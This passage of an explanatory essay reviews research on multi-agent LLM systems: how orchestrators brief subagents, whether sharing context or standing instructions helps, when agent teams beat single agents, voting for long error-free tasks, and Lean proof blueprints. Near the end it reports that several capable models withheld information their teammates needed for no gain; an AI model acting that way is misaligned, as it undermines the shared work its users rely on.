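More may have been lost one step earlier, between the customer and the orchestrator. Claude Opus 5 got the customer to reveal 65% of the relevant requirements, the most of any model, while human participants managed 83%. When Srivastava and colleagues skipped the interview and put every requirement in the task description, scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons. They didn't test whether chance could explain these differences, and each comparison used only three builds per task.

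In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues classified failures in multi-agent systems. According to Stojanovska and colleagues, these failures involve specification, coordination and verification. The search for a song instead of a novel was a specification failure, and the unreported World Bank refusals were a coordination failure. The orchestrator's acceptance of 1913 as the release year of a 2026 novel was a verification failure. Better briefs would mainly help with specification failures.

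### Should the agents share everything?

The obvious way to fix an incomplete brief is to pass on the whole history of the job. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers to share "full agent traces", meaning complete records of what an agent has read, written and done.

In Yan's example, the task is to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misreads its brief and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the user's request into both briefs might not prevent this, because in practice a request develops over a long conversation and any detail in it could matter.

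Sharing the full history would fix the misunderstanding about which game to copy, but the bird and the background could still clash because the two subagents work at the same time and neither sees the other's choices. Every action involves small decisions about things like style that nobody wrote down, and two agents will often make them differently. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in order. For jobs too long for one context window, a second model could compress the history into its key decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right.

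Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was now using several agents together. He still advised against letting many agents write code in parallel. In the arrangements that worked, one agent did the writing while others gave advice or criticism.

One of these is a reviewer that looks for bugs in Devin's code. On average it finds two bugs in each set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that the reviewer did best when it shared no context with Devin beforehand. Yan thinks this is because the reviewer has to work out what the program does from the code alone, so it can question things Devin took for granted, including bad instructions from the user. It also starts with a short context, while Devin may have been working for hours. But Yan gives no figures comparing reviewers with and without Devin's context, so outsiders can't tell how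 large the advantage is.

The writer's context is still needed after the review. Devin compares the reviewer's findings with what the user asked for and discards those that are out of scope. Without that step, the two agents might keep repeating the same exchanges or undo something the user wanted.

In an arrangement Cognition calls a "smart friend", a cheap model does the work and consults a more capable one when it gets stuck. If the cheap model passes on only part of its context, the adviser may lack the fact that matters, so Cognition copies the entire context across. The company also found that broad questions, such as "what should I do?", worked better than narrow ones. When the cheap model hasn't looked at something important, the adviser tends by default to make up a theory, so it has to learn to answer "read this file and ask me again". Cognition's first cheap model wasn't good enough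 at recognising when to ask, but the arrangement worked well between two strong models.

The reviewer and the adviser need different information. An adviser has to know what the worker has already tried, but a reviewer who has read the worker's reasoning may accept a mistaken assumption in it.

Subagents that do part of the work may perform best when they receive only the relevant parts of the orchestrator's context. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three kinds of brief on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those that received the orchestrator's whole context also got a lot of irrelevant text. The score was highest when the orchestrator selected what each subagent needed. This requires the orchestrator to identify what matters, which the orchestrators in AppSci-Bench sometimes failed to do.

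Returning a subagent's full context to the orchestrator can be as bad as passing the orchestrator's full context to a subagent. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's account of a session with four subagents, Garg (2026) describes asking the orchestrator to check on their progress. It fetched one subagent's complete transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and later did the same again. The transcripts stayed in its context window for the rest of the session. Two of the subagents also worked on the same area of the code, so each separately learned how it was built. Garg now recommends dividing work by the knowledge it requires and giving tasks that need the same understanding to one agent.

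Orchestrators may also misjudge what information a subagent already has. Yan found that Devin, when managing copies of itself, assumed they could see information that only the manager had. It also wrote overly prescriptive briefs, even when it had little context on the code. The army officers in Klein's sample similarly filled their statements of intent with method. When a subagent discovered something the other subagents needed, it didn't tell the manager to pass it on. Yan attributes this to a lack of such situations in the models' training.

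### Do standing instructions help?

Programmers can write down what an agent should know about a project so that it doesn't have to rediscover it. Many do this in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four coding agents on 438 programming tasks. Model-written files lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5% on one set and 2% on the other, differences that could easily be chance. They also raised costs by 20% to 23%, because the agents followed the instructions and did more exploring and testing. Files written by the projects' developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the model-written files.

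This is probably because the models wrote their files by reading the code. The next agent could find everything in such a file for itself, so the file may save some searching but adds no knowledge. A developer can add facts that aren't in the code. The researchers found project overviews unhelpful and recommend including only unusual requirements that the project's other documentation leaves out.

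Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two newer agents 288 times on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while OpenAI's Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the experiment would have had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. In the narrowly failed attempts Khatri examined, the agent had generally made a programming mistake or chosen a poor design, which facts about the project would not have prevented.

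The file did seem to help in one project, where it included a warning that running every test takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average task took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. But the warning plausibly helped, since an agent could otherwise learn how slow the tests were only by running them.

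Neither study shows that standing instructions are useless, because both judged success by whether the finished code passed tests. Those tests could miss violations of the project's conventions, and the AM-Bench experiment showed that agents can complete a task while breaking rules nobody told them. Gloaguen's tasks also came with detailed descriptions, some of which a model had rewritten for precision, so the agents needed less further explanation.

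Standing instructions don't always reach the subagents. Garg loaded extra guidance on design and coding into the main session and assumed subagents would follow it, but they never received it. To correct this, he required the orchestrator to name the relevant guidance in each brief and include its location.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Most proposed remedies are cheap, because they only change what the agents have to write down. Where researchers have measured the effects, they are modest or inconsistent:

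| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell subagents to report pages they couldn't open | With compulsory delegation, accuracy on economic growth rose from 0.35 to 0.44 for GPT-5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.64 for GPT-OSS |
| Tell agents not to repeat a search in other words | Repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5 |
| Give the programmer the interface as a file, not a paraphrase | No direct test yet |
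| Make a subagent say what it hands over and what it keeps | No endless delegation observed, but no comparison without the rule |

The first two results are from Stojanovska and colleagues. Even with failure reports, GPT-5 remained far below the 0.89 it reached when it did the searching itself. The researchers considered forbidding orchestrators from adding details to a question, but this would also remove helpful details. For example, naming the author of a book called *Sebring* helped a subagent find the right book. A brief could instead give the user's exact words and label any additions as guesses, so that the subagent could drop any that the evidence contradicted, though the study didn't try this.

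Some indirect evidence supports the third remedy, which Srivastava and colleagues plan to adopt. They also ran three of the models in Claude Code and Codex, where the interface was available as a file. In all 54 relevant builds, the agent read its documents. But the agent that read the file also wrote the code, so the absence of a hand-off may explain this result.

The fourth remedy is part of Lossless Context Management, which Ehrlich and Blackman built into a coding agent called Volt and describe in *LCM* (2026). It guards against a chain of subagents that each pass on their entire task, so that none of them does the work. Before a subagent can delegate to another, it has to fill in two fields, one for the work it is handing over and one for the work it is keeping. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the software refuses the request and tells it to do the job directly. The rule doesn't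 apply to the main agent, or to a subagent that splits its work among several others at once.

Volt scored 74.8 on OOLONG, a test of collecting information from very long texts, while Claude Code scored 70.3 with the same model. These scores compare two whole systems, and most of Volt's advantage probably comes from its other features. For example, it can give every item in a long list to a separate model call and check that each answer has the required format. If a field is missing, Volt sends the error back to the model for another attempt, which would catch some incomplete reports. Volt also keeps the original of every message it summarises, so an agent can recover a lost detail, provided it detects that something is missing.

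The two fields make an agent think about where to divide the work, but they don't ensure that the next agent can do its share. A subagent could keep the final check for itself, hand over everything else with a one-line brief, and still satisfy the rule.

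## When does dividing work among many AI agents pay?

Extra agents use extra tokens, and information can get lost each time one agent briefs another, so a team of agents is worth using only if it brings a benefit such as a better or faster answer. In June 2025 Anthropic reported both benefits for its research system. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's own test of research questions. Running several agents and searches at once also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

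One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. An orchestrator that divided the task among subagents found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Work like this divides well because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing who sits on another's.

Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic recommends multi-agent systems for valuable tasks that split into many parallel parts or involve more information than fits in one context window. It advises against them when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and says most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel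 than research does.

The extra tokens may account for much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with four times as many tokens might have achieved some of the same gain. To measure the effect of dividing the work, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same number of tokens.

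### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to do this with 260 configurations, each of which was one model in one arrangement on one of six benchmarks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which GPT-5 was the most capable. A single agent did everything in one conversation. The teams usually had three agents, in one of four arrangements:

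- Independent: the agents work without any contact, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out work and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds. The subagents don't talk to each other.
- Decentralised: the agents debate their answers with each other for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, but the subagents can also exchange a limited number of messages.

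All the arrangements had the same instructions and tools. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, averaged over the models, and how much better or worse the teams did relative to that:

| Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
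| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. When the question was about a merger, one subagent could read the news, another could read the official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to go through the sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them.

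The Minecraft tasks have little to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the crafting agent needed for planning.

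On average across all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, so the kind of work matters far more than whether a team does it.

The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, though their success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%). By that count, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because it includes their messages. If so, the teams' gains in finance took more tokens than it appears, and their losses elsewhere are worse.

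### Three patterns, and how firm they are

Kim and colleagues draw three general lessons from these results. One is that teams do badly on tasks that involve many tools, because sharing a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to work out how to use them. The evidence for this is weak, because the number of tools varies only between benchmarks, which leaves six cases to compare. When the statistics account for this, the pattern could be due to chance. The office tasks had the most tools, 16, yet decentralised teams did slightly better on them than single agents.

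Extra agents also tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A team then has less to improve, while the messages between agents add as much overhead as before. On the software bugs, for example, the small model GPT-5 nano fixed 1 of 20 alone and 7 in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone but no more than 11 in any team. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

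With only 20 tasks per score, luck could produce part of this pattern. A model that scores badly alone through bad luck will probably do better on its next attempt, in a team or not, and a lucky one will probably do worse. The finding that extra agents help less when a single agent does well also failed the strictest statistical test. The result that passed is that a single agent's success rate predicts success in general, which may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for several. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

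The third lesson, according to Kim and colleagues, is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, because nobody checks an agent's mistake before it reaches the final answer. An orchestrator that checks the work reduces this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the runs, of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often.

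Central checking seemed to help agents keep track of shared context. The rate of mistakes in which an agent overlooked something already established was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Hybrid teams, which had the most ways to communicate, had the most misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

Kim and colleagues combined these patterns into a formula for predicting success. It explained about 37% of the variation among held-out configurations (cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A much simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was more useful for choosing between arrangements, and correctly identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

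It did worse on newer models. A later revision tested three of them on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The model that did best alone gained least, which is consistent with the threshold. But the formula predicted that all three models would reach 52% alone and do best in hybrid teams, and both predictions were wrong for every model.

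### When no agent may see all the data

A single agent in these experiments could look up anything a team could. Teams might be more useful when there is too much information for one agent. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, which could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Every agent had to submit the answer for the whole data set. For comparison, a single agent received all the data.

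The relative coordination cost is the share of the single agent's success that the team loses:

$$1 - \frac{\text{team's success rate}}{\text{single agent's success rate}}$$

The problems come in three levels, based on Yao's theory of communication complexity. On the easiest level, such as finding the largest number, each agent needs to report only a short summary. On the next, such as keeping a running total, agents mainly need to hear from their neighbours. On the hardest, such as sorting, any agent's part of the answer may depend on anyone else's data. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent's success rate before the arrow and the team's after it:

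| Level | Two agents | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 96.7% → 82.0% (cost 15%) | 33.3% → 18.0% (cost 46%) |
| Neighbours | 90.0% → 62.0% (cost 31%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (cost 80%) |
| Everyone | 80.0% → 41.0% (cost 49%) | 26.7% → 0% (cost 100%) |

The exact losses are somewhat uncertain, because Liu and colleagues elsewhere report an average success rate of 34.4% for teams of two using the same model, well below the roughly 62% that these figures imply.

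The single agent also got worse, because the amount of data grew with the size of the team. With a hundred shares of data, it solved only 10% to 20% of the problems. The teams still succeeded at most half as often, even though each member had only a small share to read.

Many of the problems arose after the agents had started exchanging messages. In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, some agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 submitted an answer after contacting only 28 others. In 30% of runs the agents ended up with different answers, and in 29% they had all the data they needed but still miscalculated. Yao's bit counts do not include the work of deciding when enough information has arrived and combining it.

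On the easiest level, the agents often chose a leader themselves and sent everything to it, which worked well. On the hardest, having a leader made the results worse because it received more data than it could handle. Nobody had planned the communication, and a good orchestrator might have avoided some of these failures. The models were also all freely downloadable, so stronger models could do better.

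### How many agents?

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, each of which is one step of reasoning and response, grew with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, almost as quickly as the pairs in Brooks's argument. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the trend implies about 157 for ten agents. On a budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent would have 667 tokens per turn and the team of ten only 31. Most of the teams had just three or four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. Users can also raise the budget. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

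Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight small web applications, including a library system and a birthday reminder. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, so they describe eight as the most efficient size.

The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, even when the average per agent fell. For example, if one agent uses 8,000 tokens and eight agents use 3,000 each, the larger team uses three times as many in total. This part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

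Wu and colleagues then designed a team modelled on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator splits the job among specialists, decides the order of work, and passes results from one to another. The specialists rarely talk directly, so the number of links grows only in proportion to the size of the team. The researchers compared this arrangement with MetaGPT, in which agents play the roles of staff at a software company, and separately with Claude Code working as a single agent. Each comparison covered five applications:

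| System | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| Surgical team, same comparison | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |
| Surgical team, same comparison | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |

The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, which could explain much of its advantage. The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because it used about as many tokens as the surgical team. The surgical team did better on three applications, tied on one and was slightly worse on another. Five applications are too few to show that the surgical team builds better software, but its structure didn't make it worse than a single agent. Most of the extra time came from one application, an inventory system.

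Much larger teams can work if there are enough separate tasks. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, cite an industrial report of 16 Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), adding agents to that project stopped helping when they all ran into the same bug. The Chinese lab Moonshot has built a system that divides tasks among up to 300 subagents, while Claude Code's documentation warns of diminishing returns beyond a handful.

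Each new agent may also need its own copy of the same background. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) found that having many agents write files in parallel was more expensive overall than using a single loop. The agents read more text the more files they attempted, but the number of files they finished depended on a single final step that fitted the files together. This is an example of the case in the arithmetic on Wentworth's scenario where splitting the work raises the total.

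### When a long context wears an agent down

In principle, a single agent with the same information and budget should do at least as well as a team, because it can read everything the team's members would read without having to summarise any of it for another agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a review of this argument and its critics, points out that the argument assumes an agent works as well with a long context as with a short one. Real models usually do worse with a long context, so a fresh agent may do better even with an imperfect brief.

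Anchan and Sen put the two effects into one model. If step $t$ of a job fails with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and the job succeeds only if every step does, then the chance of success is

$$\prod_t (1 - \varepsilon_t) = e^{-\sum_t g_t}, \qquad g_t = -\log(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Splitting the job lowers $g_t$ for the later steps, because the agent doing them has less to read, but each hand-off adds a fixed loss, $h$, to the sum. Splitting is worthwhile when it lowers the sum of $g_t$ by more than the hand-offs add.

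Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction at a time. The task takes 1,000 tokens to describe, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for a new agent takes 300. They assume that $g = 0.002 + 0.000005c$ with $c$ tokens of context, and that each hand-off adds 0.02, which is about a 2% chance of ruining the job. With a new agent after every five transactions, these numbers give the following chances of getting the whole ledger right:

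| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

These numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task. From those measurements, they predicted that splitting the work would start to help at about ten transactions. They tested the divided system on 20, 50 and 100 transactions. It outperformed the undivided system each time, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test shorter ledgers, so the experiment doesn't confirm that splitting starts to help at about ten.

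This helps explain why the studies disagree. Kim and colleagues tried to hold the budget fixed, and most of their tasks were short enough for one agent to handle comfortably. Liu and colleagues prevented any team member from seeing all the data, so every problem that wasn't easy to summarise required many hand-offs. Anthropic let its team use far more tokens on questions that needed a lot of reading but few hand-offs, which are the best conditions for a team.

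Better models could make splitting work either more or less worthwhile. If a long context did half as much damage in the ledger example, splitting 20 transactions would raise the chance of success by 6 points instead of 14. If it did no damage, splitting would only add hand-off losses. A larger context window alone doesn't reduce the damage, since a model may accept a million tokens and still use them badly. If models got better at briefing each other, splitting would become worthwhile on shorter jobs.

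### Tests on models from late 2026

Lyu and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, on building whole programs from a specification. A single agent either did all the work or could hand parts to as many as 20 subagents at a time. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the finished programs' pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. A smaller trial with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave similar results.

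Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but the gain shrank as the models improved. One hard task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, with the original program available for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. Without subagents, it reached 75% when Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to try out every part of the original before starting. It had mostly been stopping too early, and the subagents had helped by checking more. GPT-6.1 Sol did more checking on its own and passed 88%, and subagents added only two points.

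Lyu and colleagues also let the single agent and the team run for up to 20 hours of agent time on three hard tasks. A single agent in one long conversation kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. Restarting it periodically with an empty conversation sped up its early progress in every comparison, so a user can get some of the benefit of a subagent's fresh context without a team. On a file-comparison program, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file. The team wrote separate modules and did clearly better, even at equal cost. Where the single agent also wrote modules, the difference was small or favored the single agent.

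At least one recent result favours dividing the work. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested a system that gives each subagent its own context and only the tools its task requires. On GAIA2, a benchmark with many tools, the system's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than a standard single agent's, at 36% lower cost. In Kim's experiments, all the arrangements had the same tools, so the teams couldn't benefit from hiding irrelevant ones. Having many tools may therefore be a reason to divide the work, provided each agent doesn't have to read about all of them.

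The effect of using subagents also differs between models. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has an agent build software that serves a language model to users, and measures the income per hour of computing time. When subagents were optional, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used any. When subagents were required, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had earned its income by rebuilding the software's engine. When it had to use subagents, it gave them small changes to make, without access to the chips the software ran on, and followed one subagent's advice against a major rewrite. These are single runs, so luck may have played a part.

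More capable models aren't necessarily better at working together either. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to maximise their group's revenue, and helping the others had no downside for them. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information that the others needed, even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share improved their results, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that did poorly because they lacked skill.

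## When can checking a result take the place of sharing context?

A worker needs less explanation if a quick test shows whether the work is right. Suppose the tea shop's owner wants a program that calculates postage, and gives a developer the courier's price list and 500 past orders with the correct postage for each. If the program gets all 500 right, the owner can probably use it without understanding the code. The developer doesn't have to know why the owner wants the program.

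A test like this also makes unreliable workers useful. If only one attempt in 20 is right, 60 attempts will include at least one right answer about 95% of the time, and the owner can keep one that passes. Without the test, someone would have to read 60 programs and know enough about postage and programming to judge them. In Kim's experiments, the orchestrators that checked their subagents' work had to use this kind of judgement.

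Checking helps most when each part of a job has its own test. In Simon's example of the faulty safe, ten people can work on ten dials without communicating, because each dial clicks at its correct setting. In Relay, players worked in ten-minute turns with no such test at the end of each turn, and one of their programs still contained a faulty line after 41 people had worked on it.

### A million moves without a mistake

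The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In 2025, leading language models could usually write out the moves for five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero as disks were added.

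Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got through all the moves for 20 disks by using a separate model call for each one. Every call received:

- the rules of the puzzle;
- a strategy for choosing the next move;
- the previous move;
- the current position of every disk.

In each call, the model had to return one move and the resulting positions, which then went into the next call. It didn't see any earlier moves, so it had no more to read for the millionth move than for the first.

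The strategy can be stated in two sentences. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the solver moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. With two disks, the solver moves the small disk to the second peg, the large disk to the third, and then the small disk onto the large one.

Following such a rule is easy, but a million steps leave a lot of room for slips. If each step goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance of getting $s$ steps right in a row is

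$$(1-p)^s.$$

A model that averages one mistake per 100 steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At one mistake per 1,000 steps, its chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps is about 1 in $10^{456}$. To have a 95% chance of completing them all, it could average only one mistake per 20 million steps.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If mistakes are independent and the right answer has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability

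$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power $s$ gives the chance of getting every move right. The table shows the smallest lead that makes that chance at least 95% for 20 disks:

| Mistakes per answer | Lead needed | Chance of no wrong moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 97.6% | 10 |

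The total number of votes needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the job. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of one more vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer. A job a thousand times as long would therefore need a lead of four votes instead of three, and about 1,333 times as many votes in total. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the job's length $s$, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

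Voting takes this little computation only because each call makes a single move. At one mistake per 100 moves, a call that had to make 1,000 moves would get them all right once in about 23,000 attempts. The wrong answers would nearly all be different, so any answer would need an enormous number of attempts to get ahead in the vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

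The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of three. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because a confused model tends to repeat itself. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

One move took 18 votes. Some responses mistook the bottom disk for the top one because they read a list of disks from the wrong end. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but on this move the same mistake recurred. The right answer still won, perhaps partly because the mistaken responses split their votes by giving different resulting positions for the same illegal move.

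Voting compares answers with each other, not with the truth. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes it as random redundancy rather than a deterministic check. Voting can catch slips but not a faulty instruction. For example, the Tower of Hanoi strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, it would move the whole stack to the second peg instead of the third, and the voters could still agree on every move.

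The researchers supplied that strategy, so the experiment shows that models can carry out a known method a million times, not that they can find one. The workers didn't need to understand the puzzle because whoever wrote the two sentences already did. In a preliminary test on multiplication, the agents also proposed ways to split each problem and voted on them. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But people have known good ways to split up multiplication for centuries, so this test doesn't show that the agents can find a new method either.

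### Proving a lemma without following the whole proof

Mathematicians can check parts of a job more strictly by writing their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Take the claim that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of six. The proof can rest on three smaller results, called lemmas:

- Of any two consecutive numbers, one is even.
- Of any three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of three.
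- A number that is a multiple of both two and three is a multiple of six.

Three people could each prove one lemma without knowing what the other lemmas are for. A fourth could combine the lemmas before any of them are proved, because that requires only their statements. A lemma is therefore an unusually good interface. Provided its proof is valid, nothing else about the proof affects the people who rely on the lemma. With functions, by contrast, Brooks worried that a programmer might make one slower without the interface showing it.

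For a large proof, the organisers write a blueprint, a document that states every definition and lemma in ordinary mathematical language, sketches the proofs and records which results depend on which. In late 2023 Terence Tao used a blueprint to organise the translation into Lean of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a theorem in additive combinatorics that he and three co-authors had recently proved. According to Plus Magazine, about thirty people took part, including computer scientists and people who just liked puzzles.

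Tao (2023) called the effect "decoupling" in a post during the project. People could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof. Those who understood the proof could work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field.

Somebody still had to supply the context. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) estimated he had written only about 5% of the code, because he spent most of his time on the blueprint and coordinating people. Another participant, Floris van Doorn, replied that it isn't easy to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to work on a single lemma. Even this blueprint sometimes left out standard assumptions, though the participants could easily add them.

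Tao could write most of the blueprint in advance because the proof was short and already existed in a paper. For a larger project, Tao (2023) expected a significant group of people would have to develop the blueprint while others wrote the Lean code.

Tao's next big project had no existing proofs to follow. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people, including Tao, studied 4,694 simple laws that an operation such as addition might obey. They wanted to know whether each law implies each of the others, which made 22,028,942 questions.

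For example, one question is whether the law $x \circ y = y \circ x$ implies $(x \circ y) \circ z = x \circ (y \circ z)$. To show that it doesn't, a contributor needs only one operation that obeys the first law and breaks the second, such as taking the average of two numbers. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their average, but $(0 \circ 0) \circ 4 = 2$, while $0 \circ (0 \circ 4) = 1$. Anyone can check this without knowing how the contributor thought of it. A computer search found 524 small operations that together settled 13.6 million of the questions.

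Mathematicians usually work in groups of fewer than ten people, who often know each other and check each other's arguments. That wouldn't have worked for fifty strangers with different backgrounds, so the project used Lean to check their contributions instead. Software also prevented two people from claiming the same task.

The organisers still had to understand the whole project reasonably well, because they set the tasks, reviewed the definitions and helped people who got stuck. Lean's checks also don't detect wasted work. The contributors developed a theory of one kind of object before they realised that Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already had it.

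### Agents that can't see the whole proof

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of agents translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean. Physicists can describe certain chains of quantum particles with a set of matrices, and the theorem gives the conditions under which two sets describe the same states. The core of the proof takes about 62,000 lines of code, in a library of 227,000 lines that cost $20,206 in model fees.

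No model could hold the source papers, the blueprint and the growing code in its context window at once, so an orchestrator divided the work among subagents that couldn't see its conversation. Each subagent received instructions, a set of files and sometimes background notes. Often a cheap model first searched Mathlib for useful results and wrote a memo, which a more expensive model then used to write the proof.

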